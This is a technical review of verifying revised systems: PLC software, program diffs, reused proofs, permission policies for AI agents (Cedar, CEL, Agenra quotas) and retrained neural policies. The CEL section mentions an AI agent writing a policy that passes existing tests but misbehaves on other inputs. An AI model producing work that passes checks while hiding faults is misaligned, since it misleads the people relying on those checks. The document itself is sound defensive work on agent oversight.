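4. The tool adds a flag that starts as true and becomes false for good when a reading violates the condition.
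5. A model checker tries to prove that the outputs agree in every cycle in which the flag is true.

The proof needs a statement that links the internal states of the two programs, which Beckert and colleagues call a coupling invariant. It must hold at the start, remain true after every cycle in which both programs read the same input, and imply equal outputs. This is a simulation relation adapted to controllers. If the revision did not affect a variable, the link is usually that both copies have the same value, so the tool only has to find new links for the changed parts. The model checker searches for the invariant automatically. With that search switched off, it could not solve even the smaller problems in the study.

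Beckert and colleagues call this kind of match conditional equivalence. Because the flag never becomes true again, the proof does not cover non-metallic workpieces that arrive after the first metallic one. After ten such revisions, a chain of proofs guarantees the original behaviour only while all ten conditions hold.

Some revisions change the sensors. In one, a single device that reports the crane's angle replaces three position switches, so the two programs have different inputs. The maintainer then specifies how the old and new inputs are related, for example that the first switch is on exactly when the angle is between 0 and 5 degrees. The tool assumes that this relation holds and proves that the programs' outputs are also related.

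A counterexample from the tool always shows a real difference between the programs, but it may depend on inputs the machine never produces, such as ones that put the crane in two places at once. A small model of how the crane moves removes these false alarms and can also save time. For one revision, the proof without this model relied on an extra assumption about the program and took between 15 minutes and 155 hours, depending on random choices in the model checker. With the model, the tool didn't need that assumption and finished in 2 to 21 minutes.

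The study used a small demonstration plant with 22 digital inputs and sixteen versions of its design. The tool succeeded on all the revisions. The easiest took 4 to 8 seconds and one of the largest about 22 hours, on a dual-core computer with 4 GB of memory. In four cases, the tool found a fault in which new blocks of code delayed the controller's response by one cycle for each workpiece. Testing had missed this because a cycle lasts only 4 milliseconds. Another comparison exposed a safety fault in an earlier version, where the crane could try to grab a workpiece while still moving. The outputs differed because the later version had fixed this fault.

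The method is attractive mainly because nobody has to write a full specification. *On the Preservation of the Trust by Regression Verification of PLC software* (Cha, Ulbrich and colleagues, 2019) presents it as a way to carry trust in an existing controller over to its revision. That trust comes from tests and years of operation, so it extends only to the situations they covered.

### Checking only what changed

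If there is a written specification, the old version can also be used to find which parts of the new version need checking. *Difference Verification with Conditions* (Beyer, Jakobs and Lemberger, 2020) presents a method that finds the executions a change can affect and passes only those to a verifier.

The paper's example is a short program with one branch for negative inputs and another for all other inputs. A developer corrects a formula in the second branch. The algorithm steps through both versions in parallel until their operations differ, and marks that place. It then works backwards to find every point from which an execution can still reach the change. Once an execution can no longer reach the change, the verifier can ignore it. In this example, that happens at the first test for every execution with a negative input.

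Beyer and colleagues prove that the algorithm never skips an execution that is new in the changed program. It skips executions that both versions share, including faulty ones. The method can run without any earlier verification, but it proves the whole new program correct only if the old one was correct.

They tested the method on 10,426 pairs of program versions with three verifiers and a limit of 15 minutes per run. The totals across all the programs are:

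| Verifier | Proofs, full check | Proofs, affected part only | Bugs found, full check | Bugs found, affected part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate | 1,671 | 2,246 | 2,126 | 2,195 |
| CPA-Seq | 1,127 | 1,738 | 2,534 | 1,752 |
| UAutomizer | 385 | 696 | 1,208 | 539 |

All three verifiers completed more proofs, but two of them found far fewer bugs and solved fewer tasks overall. Beyer and colleagues attribute the losses to how they connected those two verifiers. Predicate can skip executions by itself, but the other two need a preprocessor that writes a new program without the skipped parts. The new program is full of jumps and nested branches, which those verifiers handle badly.

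The tasks also suited the method. The original test programs were so tightly connected that any reasonable change affected everything, so the researchers joined pairs of unrelated programs and changed only one program in each pair. A program that is mostly one big loop is a bad case for the method, because a change in one round can affect any part of the next. Factory controllers run this kind of loop, as do most software agents, which repeatedly observe and act.

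A tool can also save work by keeping the information it has gathered about a system's components. To verify two components together, it can look for a simpler summary of the first, called an assumption. If the tool shows that the summary simulates the first component, and that the summary combined with the second component meets the specification, then the whole system meets the specification too. He and colleagues generate such summaries with a learning algorithm, which proposes a candidate and corrects it whenever either check fails.

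Earlier work could reuse a summary only if the component it described had not changed. The email repair changes both clients, so neither summary could be reused. He and colleagues therefore split the description of each client into four formulas. Two give the initial values of its state and of its "sending" flag, and two describe how these change. The repair alters only the formula for the next state, so the tool reuses its earlier results for the other three. A poor guess from the old version slows the tool but cannot produce a false proof, because the tool still checks the summary against the new components.

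On 1,018 verification tasks, the method was more than three times as fast as ordinary verification with assumptions. It was about four times as fast when the specification held before and after the revision, but the gain was smaller when the revision broke it.

### When an old proof can stay

Large proofs consist of many smaller statements that build on one another. After a revision, a tool can keep the statements that the change does not affect, provided it has a record of what each one depends on. Ding and Shang prove that every statement the tool keeps, or accepts after rechecking, follows from the revised assumptions if the following conditions hold. The record must be complete and contain no cycles. The tool must recheck every statement that depends directly or indirectly on something changed, and it may accept a statement only if it has accepted everything that statement relies on.

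A cycle would let two statements justify each other after their real support is gone, but a missing entry is easier to overlook. In the refund system, the proof that every large payment has an approval depends on two facts: the agent clears only amounts up to €100 by itself, and no step changes the amount after clearance. Suppose the record lists only the first fact, because the old version had no step that could change an amount. The maintainer then adds the unrestricted correction step described earlier. Because the clearing rule has not changed, the tool keeps the proof, even though the agent can now pay a large refund without approval. If the record had listed the full set of steps as a dependency, adding one would have triggered a new check.

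Ding and Shang also show that an old proof remains valid after a revision that only tightens the constraints on a design. Lowering the refund limit from €100 to €50 is such a change. The result holds only if the permitted inputs, the specification, the meaning of each operation and the assumptions about the environment stay the same.

How much time reuse saves depends on the revision. Ding and Shang measured it on a hand-written chain of five refinements of a matrix multiplication, each building on unchanged earlier ones. At the fifth refinement, reuse cut the number of solver queries from 92 to 27 and made checking 2.51 times as fast. When an AI agent edited an existing program, checking was only 1.25 times as fast, because the edits changed more of what the proofs relied on. Neural networks need different methods, since retraining can change every weight.

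### The cost of proving again

Much of this work assumes that full proofs take a lot of effort. The standard example is seL4, a small operating system kernel. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying the kernel's 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler. Repeating that much work after every revision is impractical.

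Proof repair changes an old proof until it fits the new version. Among the automatic methods that Beyer and colleagues survey, one keeps the valid parts of an earlier search through a program's states and resumes the search where the change invalidated it. Others store summaries of a program's functions and recompute only those that no longer hold.

Language models can now also write and repair proofs. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that the task suits them because a small, verified proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so after a mistake the model only has to try again. The checker does not protect against changes to the statement being proved, so people still have to control that statement.

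In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* showed how much less work formal verification now takes. It describes a project with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs (fuzzing). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the verification project turned existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, which Claude then proved for all inputs up to 64 MB. The proofs run to about 180 million lines in total, with roughly 600,000 for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions. Claude also found and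 fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs for the "123 verified libraries" cover only 239 test programs that call the libraries, running on a model of Linux and of RISC-V, a processor design. Each program is proved to exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs don't cover functions that these programs never call, or wrong answers that no assertion in the test would catch. For the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib, Claude also proved that the code follows the published standard.

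Other groups have since extended the approach to more common processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs of properties such as authentication and the secrecy of past messages for the messaging app Signal's encryption library, in code for the ARM processors that most phones use. AI agents wrote 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust.

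All three projects prove properties of compiled code, so an old proof no longer applies after a new release or even a change of compiler settings. If a model can easily write a new proof, saving proof effort becomes a weaker reason to compare versions. But specifications are still hard to write. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions are now the bottleneck. A revised file parser could be proved not to crash and still read every date incorrectly. Comparing it with the old parser would reveal the change without anyone having to specify what a date is.

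## How can a change to an agent's permissions be checked?

Comparing versions works well for permission policies. Most permission rules allow or deny one request at a time, with no loops and no memory of earlier requests, so a tool can often compare two policies completely. Limits on how often an agent may do something are harder to compare because each decision depends on earlier requests.

### Searching for a request with a different answer

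Suppose the refund agent may pay a refund only for the order named in its case, and only up to €100. As a formula, with "named" meaning that the order is the one in the case, the old policy is:

old = named ∧ amount ≤ 100

The shop wants to lower the limit to €50 for customers whose accounts are less than 30 days old, and to change nothing else. A maintainer replaces the rule with two new ones, either of which can allow a refund:

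new = (named ∧ amount ≤ 50) ∨ (age > 30 ∧ amount ≤ 100)

An SMT solver can find requests that only the new policy allows by searching for values that make new ∧ ¬old true. It might find a request to refund €80 for an order from a different case, made by a customer whose account is 400 days old. In this example, the maintainer forgot to repeat the order check in the rule for older accounts, so the agent could refund any order in the shop.

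The maintainer also needs to know which requests only the old policy allows. The shop wanted to refuse some of these, so the search leaves them out:

old ∧ ¬new ∧ ¬(age < 30 ∧ amount > 50)

The solver now returns a €70 refund for an account that is exactly 30 days old. The rule should have used age ≥ 30. After the maintainer fixes both mistakes, neither search has a solution. This proves that, for every order, amount and account age, the revision grants no new permissions and removes only those the shop meant to remove.

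The maintainer had to describe the intended change, but nobody had to specify the whole policy. As with other comparisons, neither search reports errors that both versions share.

### From Margrave to Cedar

*Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) developed this kind of comparison for organisations that have no written security properties. In one example, an administrator hurriedly changes a policy because sensitive data has appeared on a public web page. The data disappears from the page, but nobody knows what else the change affected.

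The tool Margrave reads policies in XACML, a standard language for access rules. It turns each policy into a decision diagram, a graph of yes-or-no questions such as "Is the user a student?" that ends in a decision. It merges the old and new diagrams so that each endpoint records both decisions. A policy can permit a request, deny it, or have no rule for it, and a fourth outcome marks combinations of attributes that the administrator has ruled out. This gives sixteen possible pairs, such as "deny before, permit now". Margrave lists every combination whose decision has changed, whereas a solver returns one example at a time.

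In one example, a university adds teaching assistants to its grading policy and carelessly gives them the same rights as professors. Margrave lists eight combinations that the new policy permits but the old one did not, four of which involve final grades. An administrator who reads the list would notice the mistake, because adding assistants should not affect final grades. Fisler and colleagues found most of the errors in their example this way without using written properties, although someone has to read the output closely.

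In 2005, Margrave took 2 milliseconds to compare two versions of a working conference-management system's policy, which had 50 yes-or-no variables, once it had loaded both. But it supported only part of XACML and left out complex conditions and data types other than text, so it could not have compared refund amounts directly. Documentation for a later version shows the comparison as a logical query for a request that one policy permits and the other does not. In the sample result, a reviewer asks to read a paper that she is assigned to review but has a conflict of interest with.

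Amazon Web Services (AWS) designed the policy language Cedar to support such analysis. Each Cedar rule permits or forbids certain requests, and the system allows a request if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does. The paper *Cedar* (2024) explains how a compiler turns these rules into formulas for an SMT solver.

Groups are the difficult part because they can contain other groups. If the solver can choose memberships freely, it might put team A inside team B and team B inside team A, and report a difference that no real organisation could produce. A formula that bans such circles for all possible groups can make the solver time out. The compiler therefore bans them only among the finitely many users, groups and resources that the policies refer to, and *Cedar* proves that this is enough. If the solver finds no difference between two policies, there is none, and any difference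 it finds can occur.

Such exact answers are possible because Cedar limits what its rules can express. Rego, a more expressive policy language, allows recursive rules and builds on the logic language Datalog. No algorithm can decide whether two Datalog programs are equivalent. For three sample applications, comparing two versions of a Cedar policy took about 45 to 134 milliseconds.

The result also depends on the schema, which lists the kinds of users, resources and actions that exist. *Cedar* tests replacing two rules, one for writing to a code repository and one for sorting its bug reports, with a single rule that lists both actions. The two versions are equivalent until a developer adds a sub-action under "write", which the combined rule covers but the separate rules don't. A change to the schema can therefore invalidate an equivalence proof even if the policy hasn't changed.

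*How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error when evaluated. A forbid rule that reads a missing field therefore forbids nothing, so the formulas must record when such errors happen.

AWS later released a command-line tool that compares two sets of Cedar policies. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* says the tool reports whether the new set is equivalent to the old one, more permissive, less permissive, or incomparable, meaning that each allows something the other does not. The faulty refund revision would be incomparable. In AWS's example, a photo-sharing application lets owners see their photos and lets everyone see public image files. A developer splits this rule into three, one of which forbids access to private files. The tool reports that the new set is less permissive, because the forbid rule also stops owners from seeing their private photos.

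The 2024 proof that Cedar's translation is exact was done by hand. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) gives a proof in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. It covers five analyses, including whether two policies are equivalent and whether a new policy allows everything the old one did. The proof assumes that the SMT solver is correct and that every user or resource the policies name exists in the data. It applies to a version of the analyses written in Lean. AWS runs a separate version written in Rust, which it tests daily against the Lean version on random inputs. AWS's older analyser for cloud permissions, Zelkova, runs a billion times a day and misses no violations, but it can report some that could never happen.

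AWS now also uses Cedar to control agents. *Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that checks each of an agent's tool calls against Cedar policies, such as a cap on refunds. Before a policy takes effect, the service looks for rules that allow everything, deny everything or have no effect.

Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026), published in August, introduced a similar verifier for the Common Expression Language (CEL), which developers use for rules such as what software may run on a cluster. Google's concern is that an AI agent may write a policy that passes the existing tests and fails on other inputs. In one example, an agent rewrites a rule that allows ports 80 and 443 in production:

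(production ∧ port = 80) ∨ (production ∧ port = 443)

The agent's version is production ∧ port = 80 ∨ port = 443. Because CEL evaluates "and" before "or", this version also allows port 443 outside production, and the verifier returns that case as a counterexample. Users can also state rules that every version must satisfy, for example that the policy denies every request that is neither approved nor made by an administrator.

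The verifier reports "Inconclusive" if a possible violation depends on a custom function that it cannot model. It searches nested data, such as lists of lists, only to a depth that the user sets. Google says every violation the verifier reports is real but, unlike Torlak, presents no machine-checked proof of the translation.

### When one call uses up another's permission

The refund agent is also limited to one call to the payment service per order. Comparing single requests cannot capture this rule, because two calls for the same refund may be identical and only the first is acceptable. *Specifying and Reasoning about Dynamic Access-Control Policies* (Dougherty, Fisler and Krishnamurthi, 2006) extended policy analysis to environments that change over time, with questions written in temporal logic. With usage limits, a revision can also change which permission a call uses up, and therefore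 what the agent can do afterwards.

*Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) studies this problem for agents built on language models. Agenra is a policy language with a monitor that checks each call before the tool runs. A policy contains an ordered list of permissions, or grants, each with a quota. The monitor checks the grants in order and counts the call against the first one that covers it and has quota left. A tool failure does not restore the quota.

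In their main example, an agent may delete object A once and object B once. Grant 1 covers one deletion of B, and grant 2 covers one deletion of A. A maintainer then widens grant 1 so that it covers one deletion of either object. The monitor handles calls as follows:

| Calls | Version | First call | Second call |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | old | charges grant 2 | charges grant 1 |
| A, then B | new | charges grant 1 | refused: grant 1 is empty and grant 2 does not cover B |
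| B, then A | old | charges grant 1 | charges grant 2 |
| B, then A | new | charges grant 1 | charges grant 2, because grant 1 is empty |
| A, then A | old | charges grant 2 | refused: grant 1 does not cover A and grant 2 is empty |
| A, then A | new | charges grant 1 | charges grant 2 |

The change only adds a permission, but it stops the agent from deleting A and then B, which is a legitimate sequence, and lets it delete A twice. A comparison of single requests would show the two versions as equivalent, because both allow the agent to delete A once or B once. A test that deletes B and then A would also pass. Barth and Mitchell described the same effect in digital-rights licences in 2006, as Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge.

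### Keeping old workflows and excluding forbidden ones

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues call a finite sequence of calls, together with the results that the services return, a client trace. Adm(P) is the set of client traces that the monitor admits under policy P when the agent starts a new task. A revision from P to P′ preserves clients if:

Adm(P) ⊆ Adm(P′)

The inclusion is the reverse of refinement, which requires every new trace to be an old one. Safety separately requires that the policy admit no sequence that does something forbidden, such as deleting A twice. Four revisions of the original two grants show that a policy can satisfy the inclusion without being safe, and vice versa. The required workflows are deleting A alone, deleting B alone, and deleting both in either order, in one call or two.

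| Revision | Required workflows kept | Allows a forbidden sequence? |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the two grants | 6 of 6 | no |
| Add another grant for deleting A at the end | 6 of 6 | yes |
| Remove the grant for A | 1 of 6 | no |
| Widen the first grant to cover A or B | 4 of 6 | yes |

The same would be true of the refund agent if the shop let it call the payment service twice per order. Every old sequence would still work, but a customer could receive the same refund twice. A revision of usage limits therefore needs two checks, one for lost workflows and one for forbidden sequences.

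### Proving that no workflow is lost

An agent can combine calls in too many ways for a maintainer to test each sequence. Agenra instead tries to produce a certificate that a revision preserves clients. A structural certificate breaks the revision into small steps of three kinds, each of which Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues have proved harmless:

- **Adding a grant at the end of the list.** The monitor reaches it only when every earlier grant has failed, so the old calls charge the same grants as before.
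- **Swapping two neighbouring grants that no call can match at once.** Their order never affects which one pays.
- **Raising a quota.**

Raising a quota is less obviously harmless, because a call may then charge a different grant. The proof shows that every old grant always has at least as much quota left in the new version as in the old. Suppose the old version charges grant j. Grant j also has quota left in the new version, so the new version charges either j or an earlier grant k that covers the call. If it charges k, k must have been empty in the old version, which would otherwise have charged it. After the charge, k has at least zero left in the new version and zero in the old one, so the statement still holds.

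For example, an agent might have three single-use grants, covering calls "A or B", "A or C" and "D". A maintainer moves the grant for D to the front and lets the agent use "A or B" twice. Agenra can certify this revision because D's grant shares no calls with the other two, which stay in the same order. It rejects a step that swaps "A or B" with "A or C", because both cover A.

If Agenra finds no structural certificate, it can try a simulation certificate. This is a simulation relation whose states are the counters that record how much of each grant the agent has used. To keep old workflows, the new policy must match each charge the old one can make.

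The widened grant fails this test. After the agent deletes A, the old policy has used grant 2 and the new one has used grant 1. The old policy still allows the agent to delete B, but the new policy has no grant left that covers this deletion.

A Python program proposes both kinds of certificate. Lean checks them using the same matching rules as the running monitor, so an error in the proposal cannot lead to a false certificate. Lean also handles values that can't be listed in full. An email's body may be any text, for example, but if no permission depends on the body, one case covers every text. If an agent looks up the recipient's address during the task, the certificate has to hold for any address the lookup returns. A further proof extends the result from the counters to the rest of the monitor, including failed calls and human approvals.

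If Lean rejects a certificate, the result is inconclusive, because the revision may still preserve every workflow.

### Could the monitor charge grants more cleverly?

No monitor can always make the right choice if it doesn't know which calls will follow. In the deletion example, it seems the monitor could have avoided losing the workflow by charging A to grant 2, which would have left grant 1 available for B.

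Suppose the agent has two grants, "A or B" and "A or C", and can use each once. The grants permit both "A, then B" and "A, then C", but the monitor has to decide which grant to count A against when the call for A arrives. If it uses "A or B", it can no longer allow B, and if it uses "A or C", it can no longer allow C. Both sequences start with A, so any fixed rule for choosing the grant will wrongly block one of them.

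Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues adapt this argument from Barth and Mitchell and check it in Lean. It applies only if the monitor cannot reassign a charge later and the two calls arrive separately. If they arrived together, the monitor could search for an assignment that works. Even with a better assignment, the widened grant would let the agent delete A twice unless the policy also limited deletions for each object. Agenra keeps the simple rule of charging the first available grant, which at least makes the effect of the list's order predictable.

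### How well the checks work

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 revisions to test the certificates. These included all 24 orderings of a policy with four grants, added and removed grants, and changes to quotas, resources and arguments. A separately written program explored every sequence that each policy allowed and found that 21 revisions preserved clients and 30 did not. Agenra certified all 21 and none of the other 30. It used structural certificates for 16 revisions and simulations for five. Two of those five still violated the separate safety specification.

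The result for the 30 harmful revisions is expected from the proofs. The result for the 21 harmless ones is weaker evidence, because the researchers chose the examples themselves. In another of their case studies, based on a server that shares software licences between departments, Agenra failed to certify a harmless reordering of overlapping grants. It is not known how often Agenra would fail to certify harmless revisions in real use.

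Agenra was also tested on one change from a real project. In April 2026, the developers of Dyad, an open-source tool for building applications with AI, raised the free quota for its basic agent from five messages to ten per time window. Agenra certified the change. With two chats to choose from, the old quota allows 63 sequences of up to five messages, counting the empty one, and the new quota allows 2,047 sequences, including all of those 63. However, Dyad gives back the quota for a failed message and starts a new window after some time, and Agenra's model includes neither behavior. The result therefore covers only successful messages, sent one at a time within a single new window.

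A further experiment tested 67 small, systematic policy edits by searching for their effects. Seven edits produced invalid policies. Of the other 60, five allowed something forbidden, 22 blocked useful behaviour, two did both, and 31 did not change the search's verdicts. A reviewer who looked only for excessive permissions would have missed 22 of the 29 harmful edits.

Checking a certificate is fast, with median times of 70 to 142 milliseconds for policies with 4 to 128 grants. But the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of values, such as addresses, that the agent must look up during the task. A test with five such values needed 472,392 cases, above the tool's limit of 200,000.

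To check safety, or to check a revision that has no certificate, Agenra can search every sequence of events up to a chosen length. One test application is allowed to email a report to a colleague only once. The search found no forbidden email in sequences of up to eight events, taking 0.8 seconds for up to six events and 154 seconds for up to eight. After the quota was raised to two, Agenra certified that every old workflow still worked, and the search found a sequence that sent the report twice.

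The certificates for the full monitor assume that the agent makes one call at a time, so they do not cover parallel calls. They also assume that services return the same results under both policies. The Python code that translates policies and passes calls to the tools is part of the trusted base, so if it runs a different call from the one Lean checked, the proof no longer applies. The certificates cover only tasks that start with unused quotas. If an agent's permissions change halfway through a task, someone has to decide how the quota it has already used counts under the new policy, just as someone has to decide how to treat an order that is halfway through a workflow when the workflow is revised.

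## Can a retrained neural policy be certified without starting again?

Permissions limit what an agent may do, but its decision policy chooses among the permitted actions. If that policy is a neural network, retraining can change every parameter and leaves no list of edits to check. Some of the old verification can still be useful if the parameters changed only a little. An engineer can also prove a range of networks acceptable before retraining and keep the new network within that range.

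### How a network is verified

A neural network passes its input through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's values by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the products and another fixed number, and applies a simple function to the sum. The function is usually ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero. In a decision policy, the last layer typically gives each action a score, and the agent takes the action with the highest score.

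A verification query names a region of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet. Suppose a tiny network scores how unusual a refund is. Its input x is the difference between this refund and the customer's average one, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The network has two hidden neurons and adds them up:

score = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The shop wants a proof that the score never exceeds 1. The simplest method starts with the range of x and calculates the range of each layer's outputs in turn. Each hidden neuron lies between 0 and 1, so the score lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the limit of 1, because the method treats the two neurons as independent, although they can never both be 1.

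The verifier can then split the problem at one ReLU. If x is at least 0, the first neuron outputs x and the second outputs 0, so the score is at most 1. If x is negative, the roles are reversed and the score is again at most 1. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general procedure. The verifier computes bounds and stops if they prove the property. Otherwise it splits a neuron into its two cases and repeats this for each, until it has proved every case or found a real counterexample.

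Only an unstable neuron, one whose input could be either positive or negative, needs a split, so n unstable neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) note in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* that the exact problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time.

Better bounds reduce the number of splits. A zonotope describes each neuron's value as a sum of shared unknowns, so it tracks which values depend on the same input. In the example, the terms containing x cancel, so a zonotope proves the limit of 1 without a split. Each unstable ReLU still adds some error, so a verifier that only computes bounds may fail to decide whether a limit holds, although it is sound.

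### From one decision to a whole run

These checks cover one pass through the network, but an agent acts repeatedly, and each action affects what it observes next. Suppose a verifier proves that a policy never pays more than €60 in one decision. The agent may still pay €180 on a single order by making three payments of €60. To rule this out, the verifier has to analyse the policy together with a model of its environment, including how payments on the same order add up.

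A verifier can check a policy over several actions by using the possible states after one action as the input region for the next, but the errors in the bounds accumulate. Induction avoids this by showing that the policy's actions never lead out of a set of acceptable states that includes the initial state. One-step checks then cover runs of any length, as long as the environment behaves as the model assumes.

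### New queries about the same network

Engineers often run many related verification queries on an unchanged network. For example, to find out how much noise an input tolerates, a tool may test one range of noise and then a narrower one. Elsaleh and colleagues save time by recording conflicts, which are combinations of ReLU cases that cannot produce a violation. If the next query only narrows the input region or the set of forbidden outputs, the conflicts remain valid and the verifier can skip those combinations. This made verification up to 1.9 times as fast on three kinds of task. It doesn't help after retraining, because every conflict depends on the old weights.

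Another method reuses part of a proof as a template. A template is a set of value ranges, one for each neuron in a middle layer, for which the verifier has already proved the output correct. If the ranges for a new query fall within the template's ranges, the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (August 2026), Das, Ugare and colleagues studied when proof sharing works. They used six networks for handwritten digits and six for small photographs. Every network had seven layers of 200 neurons, and the six in each set were each trained in a different way. For each network, they took 100 images and generated up to about 1,000 queries per image, such as whether changing up to 30 random pixels could alter the network's answer. They measured how many queries fitted a single template and how many neurons stayed stable across the queries.

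Unstable neurons explain most of the failures. If a neuron's range crosses zero in one query, it must also cross zero in any template that contains that query. A template that covers many different queries therefore has all of their unstable neurons. Each one adds error in the layers that follow, until the verifier can no longer prove the template. Building and comparing many small templates instead takes time. Queries tend to be more alike in later layers, but by then there is little work left to skip. For example, a template after layer 3 of 7 that fits 60% of the queries saves at most 0.6 × 4/7, or about 34%, of the work.

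Das and colleagues also built a tool that samples 200 queries per image to decide whether templates are worth using and where to put them. On average, it was 1.13 times as fast as an earlier method that always put one template at the same layers. Compared with no reuse, it ranged from about 4% slower to 2.1 times as fast. The earlier method slowed verification by up to 14% on networks that did not suit it.

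The networks in this speed test had between 1,400 and 8,448 neurons. Without reuse, a query took about 4 to 12 milliseconds on a machine with a data-centre graphics processor. The verifier was this fast because it used bounds without splits, but it proved between 13% and 99% of the queries, depending on the network and the type of bound. The results do not apply to language models, which have billions of weights.

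### The same query about a changed network

Retraining changes the weights but usually not the query. Das and colleagues point out that a program edit tends to affect a small part of the code, whereas a network update changes weights across many layers. However, the layout of the neurons often stays the same, and a verifier can use that.

Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, start from the final tree of case splits from the old network's verification. They adjust the tree according to how much each split helped, then check the new network in every remaining case. This is sound whatever the new weights are, because each ReLU's input is still either negative or not, so the cases still cover every input. The verifier reuses the old tree only to choose where to split, and has to compute all the bounds again. The old splits are likely to be useful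 if the weights have changed little.

A 2022 method by Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, which Das and colleagues summarise, reuses a network's templates on approximate versions of it. *MUC-G4* (2025) reuses small sets of contradictory constraints from the old proof. Most of these sets remained valid after quantisation, which stores each weight with less precision. Pruning, which removes weights, disturbed the neurons more, and the search required more computation. Overall running times were still unsatisfactory, which *MUC-G4* attributes largely to the basic solver it used. Retraining on new data is meant to change what the network does, whereas quantisation and pruning are meant to preserve it, so an old proof will probably help less after retraining.

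### Bounding the difference between two networks

A verifier can also compare the two networks directly. Suppose that for a set of suspicious requests, the old policy always scores "ask a manager" at least 0.5 above "pay". If every score in the new policy is within 0.2 of the old one, the lead can shrink by at most 0.4, 0.2 from each score. "Ask a manager" still leads by at least 0.1, so the new policy also asks a manager. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) proves the general rule that a guarantee carries over if the lead is more than twice the largest difference in the scores. It uses the rule to transfer guarantees from a pruned network to the original.

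Finding a good bound on the difference between the original and retrained networks' outputs requires analysing both networks together. Suppose a neuron computed 2x before retraining and computes 2.1x afterwards, with x between 0 and 1. Separate analysis gives the ranges 0 to 2 and 0 to 2.1, which would allow a difference of up to 2.1. Since both versions receive the same x, the real difference is at most 0.1.

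Differential verification tracks this difference through the layers. For an old weight w₁ with input x₁ and a new weight w₂ with input x₂:

w₁x₁ − w₂x₂ = w₁(x₁ − x₂) + (w₁ − w₂)x₂

The term w₁(x₁ − x₂) carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and (w₁ − w₂)x₂ adds the difference that this layer introduces. A ReLU never makes a difference larger, but an exact bound on its effect is not always possible.

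Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, built a tool called VeryDiff that computes zonotopes for both networks and for their difference. They compared it with α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier, on networks that developers had pruned and in some cases trained further:

| Networks | Proofs by VeryDiff | Proofs by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 150 | 121 |
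| Handwritten digits | 352 | 175 |
| Particle collisions at CERN | 77 | 18 |

On the CERN queries that both VeryDiff and α,β-CROWN solved, VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times as fast. α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples for the digit networks (110 against 62). VeryDiff's advantage can shrink as the difference between the two networks' weights grows. If an engineer retrains a policy from a new random start, its neurons no longer correspond to the old ones, so VeryDiff is unlikely to help even if the two policies behave alike.

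For the first two rows, VeryDiff had to prove that the outputs stay close. A policy's users usually care whether it chooses the same action, and close outputs don't guarantee that. If the old policy's two best scores are almost equal, a tiny change can reverse them. Teuber and colleagues prove that deciding whether two ReLU networks always make the same choice is coNP-complete, so in the worst case it is as hard as verifying a single network. They also found that tracking the difference between the networks' outputs slows this check down.

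They therefore require agreement only where the old network is confident, which is the property in the CERN row. If the old policy gives an action a probability of at least 90%, that action's score exceeds every other score by at least ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. The new policy can choose differently only if retraining has removed that whole lead, and a bound on the difference can often rule this out. The guarantee does not cover requests where the old policy was unsure, and it has little value where the old policy was confidently wrong.

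*Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) adapts VeryDiff to compare a network with a version that replaces its activation functions with polynomials. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) uses similar bounds to check that one network gives similar outputs for similar inputs. Fukuda and colleagues study the same problem and split cases by whether the difference between two runs is positive or negative at a neuron. On 817 instances, their tool solved more and ran faster than tools that split on single neurons. But according to *SimCert* (2026), developers still mostly measure how much accuracy a pruned network has lost by testing it.

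### Proving a region of weights in advance

The refund shop could prove its rule for every limit from €0 to €100 and then change the limit freely within that range. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, do the same for the weights of a network. Let θ stand for all the weights, and let φ(θ, x, y) be a penalty for the network's answer to input x when the correct answer is y, for example 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. A connected region T that contains the current weights is a locally invariant domain if:

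E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

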